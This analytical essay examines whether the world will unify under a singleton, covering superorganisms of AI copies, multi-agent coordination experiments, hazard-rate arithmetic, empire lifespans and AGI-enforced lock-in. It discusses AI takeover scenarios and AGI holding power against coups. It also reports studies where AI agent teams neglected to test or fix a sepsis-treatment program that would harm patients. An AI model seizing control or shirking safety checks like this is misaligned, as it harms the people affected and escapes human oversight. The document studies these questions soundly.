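If anyone could copy a skilled emulation cheaply, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. A superorganism with a modest advantage could then bid up hardware prices until its self-concerned competitors could no longer afford to run. Governments might forbid this, but a country that allowed it could outgrow the others.

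Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely, although the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for a country of self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies as it built more hardware. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter it much less.

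The argument so far leads to a world of superorganisms, which could include many rivals. Shulman's last step is a treaty that they enforce with joint inspection teams. Each team contains copies from every member and runs inside a program whose code everyone can read. Any inspector can raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide secret signals in them. The members regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they cannot take military secrets home. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could combine in this way to form a singleton.

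Resetting the inspectors addresses one of the problems states face, because a country could open its bases without teaching its rivals how to attack them. But the inspectors have to run on somebody's computers, and whoever guards those computers could switch the inspectors off on the first day of a war.

Shulman made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Some of the argument's conditions already hold for AI models. Companies run huge numbers of identical copies and end each one when its task is finished. The essay *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers will have strong incentives to copy an AGI many times and let the copies share what they learn.

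AIs with different goals might also merge on purpose. Dai had earlier suggested that they could do something like combining their utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes. If one AI held 60% of the power and another 40%, they could build a successor that weighted their goals in the same proportion. Both might prefer this to fighting. They would still have to agree on the weights and check that neither had tampered with the successor. An AI also may not have an explicit utility function to combine.

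### Hanson's case for many

Hanson thinks these arguments greatly overstate how much minds gain by sharing values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he points out that the parts of one brain share their values closely, while members of a family or species share theirs much less. Teams and firms are likewise more united than nations. If sharing values were easy and valuable at every scale, evolution and competition should have produced more of it in the largest groups.

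Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which a large system could store everywhere using very few resources. He doubts that anyone could separate values from the rest of a mind so neatly. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

Shulman's remedy is to delete copies before they change, but a copy deleted that early can't learn much from its work. If copies do specialise, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. The version that is best on average may be worse at every task than the specialist for that task. Intense loyalty could also have a drawback. Evolution has already fitted human minds for strongly loyal teams, so Hanson expects that making them even more loyal would make them worse at something else,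 such as thinking flexibly.

He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its running costs. Emulations would already need property rights to protect them from unrelated emulations, so applying the same rights among copies of one mind would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that copies with the same training could cooperate more easily and that organisations might become somewhat larger, but he sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch" that would take them to the scale of a civilisation.

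Hanson argues in *Missing Coordination* that large gains from unity often go unclaimed. A common world language would make trade much easier, for example, but national governments that once worked hard to spread a common language at home make little effort to agree on one with each other. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he called the idea that all AGIs would naturally merge into a single system quite implausible, and attributed it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

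The biological pattern is weaker evidence about software than about animals. Training a neural network adjusts all its parts towards one objective, whereas no firm can inspect its employees' brains. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* also pointed out that the members of a superorganism could differ in most of their values as long as each put the group's orders above its own life and wishes. That one disposition might be much easier to keep stable than a whole mind.

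Hanson's point about contracts is harder to answer. Technologies that make merging easier would also make trading easier, so AI companies might not need to merge, just as states with enforceable treaties might not need a singleton. Better communication could therefore lead to one giant organisation or to a dense network of independent ones.

### When selection leaves more than one winner

Competition might produce a single winner even if nobody planned a merger. In a standard mathematical model of selection, a policy (π) is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation, and S(π) measures how successful it is. The share of agents that follow each policy is

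p(π) = e^(βS(π)) / Z

where β is the strength of selection and Z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose there are two policies, with success scores of 1 and 0.9. If β is 10, the better policy has 73% of the population. If β is 100, it has 99.995%. Under very strong selection, everyone ends up following the best policy.

Copies of an AI with identical policies form a single agent only if they also work for a shared goal, as the members of a superorganism do. Otherwise they can be rivals, like two rulers who want the same throne.

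The model also assumes that a policy's success does not depend on what others do, but in nature it usually does. A predator that becomes very good at catching one kind of prey soon has less of it to catch, and the surviving prey evolve better defences. In a simple example, type A agents earn 10 units when they are rare and lose one unit for every tenth of the population they make up, while type B agents always earn 4. Type A spreads until it makes up 60% of the population, where both types earn 4. Stronger selection only brings the population back to this mixture faster. Other populations cycle endlessly, but they can also keep their variety.

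General intelligence might be an exception. Humans swim worse than dolphins but can build submarines. If more intelligence always brought more success, whatever rivals did, a niche would protect nobody, because a more capable agent could copy any rival's strategy and would also have strategies the rival lacked. It could run a different specialist in every niche, much as one body contains neurons, liver cells and immune cells. Like those cells, the specialists would hold no resources of their own and could not choose their own goals. The agent would also need something like an immune system to stop any that tried.

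Copying may not work so well, for several reasons. Intelligence requires energy and hardware, so beyond some point more of it may not be worth the resources. Some strategies also depend on position. An agent might understand exactly how a port makes money and still be unable to copy it without a harbour. An agent that is better in general may also not be better at every task, but general AI models have recently taken over many tasks that once seemed to need specialised ones, which weakens this objection. Finally, weaker agents could combine against the leader before it had copied them all.

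Whether advanced AI systems merge or stay rivals depends on whether a single agent can reproduce internally, just as efficiently, every benefit of having independent minds. If it can, independence has no economic use left, and strong enough competition will eliminate it. If merging always loses some benefit, competition may preserve independent minds. Exploration may be one such benefit, because an independent mind can pursue an idea that a superior would have stopped. Most of these ideas fail, but a few turn out to be important.

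Evidence that groups think better than individuals does not settle whether AI systems would merge or stay rivals. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents with different ways of thinking than from one superintelligent agent. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports an experiment in which groups of limited agents beat a more powerful system working alone on several tasks. The agents learned through bidding and rewards when to contribute, and no controller assigned roles. But the researchers owned the whole market and could have switched it off. A singleton could run a similar market of disagreeing agents within itself. Variety therefore favours a multipolar world only if agents that cannot refuse orders would not be useful.

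Even if independence had no economic use, rivals would not necessarily disappear. An inefficient state with nuclear weapons does not go out of business.

### How well do AI agents work together today?

Experiments have found that even copies of one model can work together badly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic and had the same goal. In one task, they wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

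The teams made different choices from single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others.

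Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves problems for someone else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it after noticing. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for safety and the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

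This supports Hanson's claim that agents can share values perfectly and still coordinate poorly. But the remedy was simple, which fits Dai's view that coordination between AIs could become very easy.

Copies also have trouble when they need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had AI agents choose between two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to finish. The recovered server could handle six and the other could handle two. When agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the recovered server was working again, all nine chose it in all 24 trials, so they finished six jobs instead of a possible eight. With two other models, giving each agent a different number helped them spread out, even without instructions for using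 it.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same researchers found a larger effect on simulated roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made 50 GPT agents crowd onto one road. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In both studies each agent pursued its own interests, so the results are more relevant to rivals that run on the same model than to superorganisms.

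*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three settings. In the clinic, the score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. In the other two settings, it is a percentage of the best possible result.

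| Setting | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Sharing a computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merging code before a deadline | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 97% |
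| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

Larger teams did worse partly because many of their members never acted. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

These results give some support to both sides. The coordinator's advantage gives people a reason to hand their affairs to one agent, as Dai's argument predicts. But separate agents overtook the coordinator in most of these tests once they had a leader, a list of priorities or better instructions, as Hanson would expect. The comparison somewhat favors the separate agents, because it uses their improved scores but the coordinator's baseline ones.

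These experiments reveal little about advanced AI. Their agents worked in separate contexts and communicated through messages and shared files, whereas the case for superorganisms depends on minds that can copy skills and memories directly. There is also no clear trend to extrapolate, since the most capable model in *Aligning AI Teams* had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Teams can also achieve a great deal when the work suits them. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Because every trial began with fresh copies, the experiments could not test Hanson's concern that copies would diverge over years of different work.

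## Does any lasting chance of unification make a singleton certain in the end?

Conquest, treaties, shared values and merging AI systems all face serious obstacles, and none looks likely to unite the world in any particular decade. But the singleton hypothesis has no deadline, so a small chance might be enough if it never goes away. Suppose a divided world has some chance of uniting every year, and a united world never divides again. The world then stays divided only if it avoids unification every year, so given enough time, unification seems almost bound to happen.

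This argument is a reconstruction from two remarks by Bostrom, who never spelled it out. In his 2005 paper, he wrote that a singleton will "eventually" form and that it "might be perpetually stable" once it has.

Other writers have made similar arguments about broader subjects. The closest is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They write that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, it will probably end up in one given enough time. Their subject is lock-in, where a feature of the world becomes fixed for a very long time, so the stable state need not be a singleton and could even be human extinction. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, describes the same asymmetry for individual societies. A society that stays open to change keeps getting new chances to fix its main features permanently,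 while a few years under a government that wants to fix them might be enough to do it.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, compares the idea to a golf ball that rolls around a course at random until it drops into a hole. Probability theorists call such a hole an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. Tomasik adds that the ball may never fall in, or something may knock it out again. He was writing about whether a civilisation's goals will become fixed, but both caveats also apply to singletons.

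### The arithmetic

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. If the hazard of unification is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance that the world stays divided for n years is the product of the chances that it stays divided in each of them. The chance that it has united by then is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

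If lasting unification has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens within n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. Lowering the yearly chance only postpones unification, as long as the chance stays constant and above zero. At 0.01% a year, the probability takes about 46,000 years to pass 99%.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applied the same formula to anything someone might want to preserve, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. If the yearly risk of destruction is constant, the chance of surviving for ever is exactly zero, however small the risk. Permanent survival is possible only if the risk keeps shrinking towards zero. The same reasoning applies to a divided world, with unification in place of destruction.

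### A chance that fades away

Now let the hazard start at 0.1% and fall by 1% of its value each year, to 0.099%, then about 0.098%, and so on. It never reaches zero, so the world has a chance of uniting every year for ever. But the yearly hazards add up to only

0.001 + 0.00099 + 0.00098 + … = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

and the chance that the world ever unites is about 9.5%. Eubanks has a helpful way to describe such cases. If a fraction b of the risk remains each year, the whole infinite future carries as much risk as 1 / (1 − b) years at the starting rate. Here b is 0.99, so eternity is only as dangerous to a divided world as the first 100 years would be if the hazard stayed at 0.1%. Nearly all of the risk falls within the first 500 years, and a million more add almost nothing.

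Unification is certain in the end if the yearly hazards sum to infinity. For any hazard h, 1 − h is no larger than e^(−h), so if the hazards so far add up to H, the chance that the world is still divided is at most e^(−H), which shrinks to zero as H grows without limit. If H stays finite, and unification is not certain in any single year, the world has some chance of remaining divided forever.

The table compares four hazards that all start at about 0.1% and are positive in every year.

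| Hazard in year n | United within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1 / (1,000 + n) | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 1,000 / (1,000 + n)² | 39% | 60% | 63% |
| Falls by 1% each year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The second hazard halves in the first thousand years and keeps shrinking towards zero, but slowly enough that the world still unites in the end. The third shrinks a little faster, enough that the world may never unite. There is always some chance of unification in all four cases, so a lasting chance does not by itself make a singleton certain, or even likely.

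People have had much the same debate about nuclear war. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recalls that in 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons have since argued that nuclear war must happen sooner or later, because even halving the risk every year never brings it to zero. The risk would indeed never reach zero, but if it started at 1% and halved every year, the total for all time would be only about 2%. The physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, similarly calculated that a risk of 1% this year, falling by a fifth each year, would total 5% for all time.

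The Strategist also objects to treating years as independent, since what happens in one changes the odds in the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. A bid for world domination that nearly succeeded might likewise frighten other states into building much better defences, or it might exhaust them and make the next bid easier. The formula allows for both effects because each hazard is conditional on everything that has happened so far, whereas assuming a constant hazard excludes them.

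### An open route that nobody takes

Even if a route to unity is always available, the chance that anyone takes it could be zero. Heitzig (2026) studied this in *Does the grand coalition form?* with a mathematical model in which players repeatedly sign and cancel binding agreements. His running example is countries that link their carbon markets. Small groups can link first and then join larger ones. At any moment, all the players could sign a single agreement and share the gains so that each is better off. Heitzig asks separately whether this grand coalition forms ("arrival") and whether it lasts once it has formed ("persistence").

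In the model, once the players form a grand coalition, they never leave it, even if any member is free to quit. No smaller arrangement is permanent. Heitzig proved that the grand coalition forms if there are only three players, if the players care little enough about the future, or if every player prefers every possible version of it to every smaller arrangement. Without such conditions, the players might keep forming and dissolving partial agreements forever.

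Heitzig found a four-player example, under an earlier, weaker rule about which moves are worth making, in which two pairs took turns forming and breaking up and the global agreement never came. Every player would have liked some version of the agreement, but the terms depended on who held the advantage at signing, and the players whose consent was needed were always the ones who would do badly under those terms. Under his present rule, he has ruled out cycles that follow a fixed schedule, but he has not settled whether the players could cycle at random forever.

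Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, calls a world state the only stable equilibrium in global politics. In Heitzig's model, the grand coalition is also the only stable outcome, but that alone does not guarantee that the players reach it. The model also favors unification by letting players compensate each other with side payments of any size. He reports that without these payments, much of the case that players will reach the grand coalition fails.

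Faster bargaining would not obviously help unification. If AI negotiators could exchange proposals every few seconds, each side would lose almost nothing by spending a round outside the grand coalition, so it could hold out for better terms. Heitzig finds that this is the difficult case for reaching the grand coalition.

### What could bring the hazard to zero?

The best candidate for something that could permanently prevent unification is a lasting advantage for defence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* observes that past advantages of this kind were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured the defender until someone invented a way to overcome them. But invention may eventually reach what Forethought calls "technological maturity", the point at which society has discovered every major technology. If defence were still much easier than attack at that point, no new weapon would upset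 the balance, and independent powers might hold what they had indefinitely.

Maturity would matter even without a strong defence, because some of the chance of unification comes from new inventions rather than the passage of time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper about catastrophes caused by AI, separates risk that builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability from risk that comes with each advance to a higher one. The same distinction applies to unification. If fifty major breakthroughs remain, and each has a 2% chance of letting one actor take over the world, the total chance is about 64%. That total is the same whether the breakthroughs take a century or a million years, and this source adds no further risk after the last one.

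Nuclear deterrence is a much less convincing way to keep the world divided for ever. The cryptographer Martin Hellman puts the risk that it will fail at roughly 1% a year. If that rate never changed, deterrence would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. It could be permanent only if the risk kept falling, as in Garwin's calculation. But its failure would not necessarily unite the world. A nuclear war might leave one power able to rule the survivors, several damaged states that rebuild and start again, or no survivors.

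Unification could also become less and less likely if the number of independent powers keeps growing. Eubanks imagines an owner who adds one backup drive a year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. A constant risk of something that destroys them all at once, such as a giant comet, reduces the chance to zero. In a world of many independent powers, a weapon or an AI that could defeat all of them together would be the equivalent of the comet.

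### What could keep it above zero?

A strong defence stops conquest, but the world might still unite in another way. The yearly chance of unification falls to zero only if the chance by every route does. If conquest became impossible but states still had a 0.01% chance each year of uniting voluntarily, the world would have a 63% chance of uniting within 10,000 years.

Some causes of unification are also very hard to foresee. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether a single state will ever control all of the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious approach, studying the Persian and Byzantine empires, would have missed the rise of Islam. New religions and ideologies could appear long after the last important invention.

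Assadi also points out that one country could pull ahead without any breakthrough if its rivals stagnated. A country with 15% of world output that grew by 2% a year for 200 years, while every other economy stood still, would end up with 90%. Treaties that hold back AI developers may not remove the chance of a singleton either. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a multipolar world kept in place by such treaties, in which shifts in power among the developers, or among the machines, could still produce a singleton.

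Forethought's 2023 essay gives a subtler reason to take the argument seriously. It argues that if many stable states now seem reasonably likely, and society later reaches a point where all of them are permanently very unlikely, something must already have stabilised society to some degree. For a singleton, this means that if unification became permanently out of reach, something would have locked in the world's division. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar point about a different threshold, the moment when deliberate choice starts to determine the world's long-run direction. It argues that some agent or group will very likely cross this threshold eventually, and that avoiding it would itself take some deliberate steering.

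Anyone who expects rival powers to last forever therefore needs to explain what would keep them from unifying. Technological maturity combined with strong defences could keep them apart without any plan or central authority. Karnofsky suggests another possibility, in which the major powers divide the galaxy between them and commit never to enter each other's territory.

### Other permanent outcomes

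Unification may also lose a race against some other outcome that nobody can reverse. Extinction is one. Another is permanent dispersal, in which groups spread so far through space that no authority could ever unite them. If the yearly hazards of unification, extinction and dispersal are u, e and d, and their proportions never change, the chance that unification comes first is

u / (u + e + d)

If the chance is 0.1% a year for unification and 0.05% for each of the others, the chance that unification happens first is 0.1 / 0.2, or one half. Extra time cannot raise it above that. After a thousand years, there is an 86% chance that one of the three has happened, but only a 43% chance that it was unification. After a million years, the figures are nearly 100% and 50%.

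The odds would change if the hazards fell at different speeds. If humanity eliminated the other two risks after 200 years and the hazard of unification stayed the same, a singleton would come first about 84% of the time. If instead strong defences eliminated the hazard of unification after 200 years, the figure would be about 16%.

Human extinction would not necessarily rule out a singleton, because the hypothesis covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* puts the chance above 50% that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Evolution would have hundreds of millions of years to produce such a species before the Earth became uninhabitable. The new civilisation could then form a singleton.

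An AI takeover could end human control and create a singleton at the same time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, another LessWrong essay, gives a 17% chance that one nation will use superintelligence to control the future, 25% that several powers will remain and 58% that humanity will lose control or die out. The 58% includes worlds that a single AI rules, so on these odds the chance of a singleton could be anywhere from 17% to 75%. It could be even higher, because the essay counts a world as multipolar if no nation can dominate the others before 2100, and some of those worlds might unite later.

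### Singletons that break up

The absorbing-state argument also assumes that a united world never divides again. Suppose singletons form at 0.1% a year but break up at 0.2%. Over a long period, the world must unite about as often as it divides. If s is the share of time that it spends united, then

0.1% × (1 − s) = 0.2% × s

so s is one third. The average singleton lasts 500 years and the average period of division lasts 1,000. In a million years, the world would go through more than 600 singletons. Bostrom's hypothesis would be true from the moment the first one formed, yet at any date in the distant future the world would be twice as likely to be divided as united.

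Regional history looks a little like this model. By Wilkinson's averages, universal empires lasted about 200 years and systems of rival states about 380. If the two simply alternated, a region would be united about 34% of the time.

The risk of break-up might fall over time, however. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a world government that is secure for only ten years but uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty more. If the risk of break-up is 20% in the first period and halves in each one after that, the government has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 20% in every period, the government is certain to break up eventually, but the periods grow so long that it has an 11% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

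This partly rescues the argument, because the first singleton does not have to be the permanent one. If each singleton has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and new ones keep forming after old ones collapse, one will eventually last, on average the twentieth. For that to happen, the world would have to keep its chance of uniting after each collapse and avoid extinction and permanent dispersal.

Repeated small risks can add up to end a singleton as well as a divided world. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI that cannot prove its changes to itself correct will certainly go wrong over a billion of them, because each has its own chance of failure. Even if that chance were only one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. An AI singleton whose goals changed would still be a singleton, unless its new goals led it to give up power. *The Choice Transition*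 notes that a singleton need not care about the long-term future, which makes it more plausible that one might gradually give up control.

Any singleton may also face outside dangers it cannot escape. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. "Never" in the original argument may therefore have to mean "not for a very long time".

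### Can history reveal the hazard?

There has never been a world singleton, but that record is compatible with a yearly chance of unification, or hazard, of zero and with some quite high hazards. A common statistical test finds the highest constant hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of no singleton over the whole record. If the record covers 5,000 years of states, that limit is about 0.06% a year. If it covers only the 180 years or so since the telegraph made rapid worldwide communication possible, the limit is about 1.7% a year. Over the next century, the chance of unification would be at most 6% under the first limit and 82% under the second.

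The shorter period seems more relevant, because a world government was not technologically feasible for most of the longer one. Wilkinson's average of 380 years between regional unifications would suggest about a 0.26% chance of unification each year, but those conquerors faced no nuclear weapons.

The long-run result depends on how the hazard changes, so knowing today's hazard exactly would not settle the question. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a constant hazard of 0.1% a year and to one that starts there and falls by 1% a year. A singleton is certain in the end on the first view and has a 9.5% chance on the second, so this person should put the overall chance at about 55%. Another hundred years without a singleton would be almost equally likely on both views, so it would lower the probability of the constant hazard only from 50% to about 49%, and the overall chance of a singleton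 to 51%.

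## Would a singleton last once it had formed?

Premise 4 is that a singleton would last. No singleton has ever existed, so the closest evidence is how long empires and states have survived. Most lasted no more than a few centuries. Unlike all of them, a singleton would have no rivals, and it might also have AGI.

### How long empires last

In 2011 the scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates that Taagepera had compiled. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans roughly fitted a constant hazard rate, so an empire that had lasted 200 years was about as likely to end in the following year as one that had lasted 20.

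Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210. If the risk is constant, the chance that an empire lasts at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/298)

so 37% of empires reach 300 years and 3.5% reach 1,000. The data fit this curve well. Ciliberti explains the constant risk by competition. An old empire has more experience than a young one, but its neighbours keep adapting too, so it never gets safely ahead.

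Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They used survival analysis, which studies how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they analysed two databases, one of 324 pre-modern states and the other, Seshat, of 291 polities. In both, a state's risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then held steady at a high level.

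The disagreement may come partly from what each study counts as an ending. The first of these databases, which Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, counts some changes of dynasty or constitution as endings, such as Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire as a single case that lasted just over a thousand years, and the Byzantine Empire as another. Kemp also left out 30 polities that were hard to date or might not have been states, including Elam and Venice, two of Ciliberti's five longest-lived cases. But Kemp and his co-authors report in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* that the ageing pattern remained when they excluded dynasties.

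Both studies probably overstate the danger to a singleton. If a general overthrew a world dictator and kept the world state intact, a historian might record the end of a regime, but the singleton would continue under a new ruler.

Even so, a singleton would have to be far more stable than any past state to last very long. For it to have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, its risk of ending in any given year could be no more than about one in 9.5 million. The empires Ciliberti studied had a yearly risk of about one in 300, which is some 32,000 times higher.

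### Which causes need a rival?

A singleton could escape some of the things that ended past states simply because it had no neighbours.

| Cause | Example | Does it need outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Spain's defeat of the Aztec empire | Yes |
| A better life visible abroad | Soviet officials' loss of faith in communism | Yes |
| Succession | China's reforms after Mao's death | No |
| Secession | The American colonies' break with Britain | No, though France helped the colonists |
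| Elite conflict | Coups and warlords that ended Chinese dynasties | No |
| Loss of revenue | The French monarchy's bankruptcy before 1789 | No, though foreign wars had caused much of the debt |
| Changing beliefs | The part Protestantism played in the Dutch revolt against Spain | No |
| Natural disaster | Severe drought | No |

Natural disasters often bring down states that were already weak. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether it survives them.

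A computer model of Old World farming states suggests that a state without rivals would still collapse, but from within. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a state's population grows until no elite positions are left, and the state then collapses from within. This happens to 30% of the simulated states, while growing neighbours annex the other 70%. But the largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals are big enough to invade them, and they don't last especially long.

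This suggests that a singleton might not last, since a world state would be the largest empire of all. The evidence is limited, though, because the model assumes that every farming state will eventually run out of elite positions. A world with birth control, economic growth or AI officials might avoid that problem.

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, modelled factions that choose between accepting their place in a state and rebelling at some loss to themselves. In their model, a little discontent usually does no harm, but it can bring the state down suddenly once political inequality has built up far enough. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test this, but it loosely fits Ciliberti's finding that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically showed no sign of shrinking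 before they fell. The rulers of a singleton might therefore have little warning of its collapse.

Losing every rival could even make internal conflict worse, since fear of a common enemy helps to hold states together.

### Caplan's world without foreigners

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian regime, which tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives, could rule the whole world for a very long time. He thinks the lack of foreigners would help such a regime enormously.

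The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, as Caplan notes in *What the Future Holds*. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened when new leaders took over. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese people return to relatively normal lives.

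Caplan argued, in a summary on Econlib (2005), that a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders chooses successors who believe in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime can't isolate its future leaders from them without falling dangerously behind, but contact with richer, happier foreigners makes those leaders doubt the system. A world regime wouldn't face this problem, because there would be no free countries for it to fall behind or for its officials to envy. Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

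World government alone would not solve that problem, because leaders would still die. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate from 221 BC to AD 1911, with a half-life of ten years. At that rate, a world government would change rulers about 69 times in a thousand years. If each new ruler had a 1% chance of dismantling the regime, the regime would have about a 50% chance of lasting that long.

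Some evidence suggests that ageing matters less than Caplan thinks. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways first. But Stalin and Mao both died in office, and a world regime that had eliminated invasion and made coups very difficult would be more like theirs than like the average dictatorship.

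In the passage of the chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. This figure combines the chance that one forms with the chance that it lasts. For example, someone who put the chance of one forming at 10% would have to give it an even chance of lasting a thousand years to agree with Caplan's 5%.

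The argument also has little bearing on other kinds of singleton. A democratic world government would regularly replace its leaders on purpose, and it would not need to keep them ignorant of a better life elsewhere.

### How AGI could hold an institution in place

AGI might solve the succession problem and remove most other internal causes of collapse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let an institution pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible. They assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it, and that an AGI's builders can give it the goals they intend.

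The institution would first need a precise record of its goals. Written rules leave gaps that their writers may not be around to fill. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology, for example. The institution could instead store a whole mind, either an upload of a founder or an AGI that had discussed hundreds of hard cases with the founders. Its officials could start up this mind whenever a new question arose.

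Digital copies can stay exact because errors can be corrected. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage between checks, and a computer restores the version found in most copies. With three copies the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits the computer would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would keep backups all over the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

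AGIs would also replace the people rulers now depend on. A coup usually succeeds because soldiers or police join it or let it happen, and AGIs that shared the institution's goals would do neither. They could also run the power stations and factories, so a general strike would achieve nothing. They would not age, and backups would protect them from accidents and assassins.

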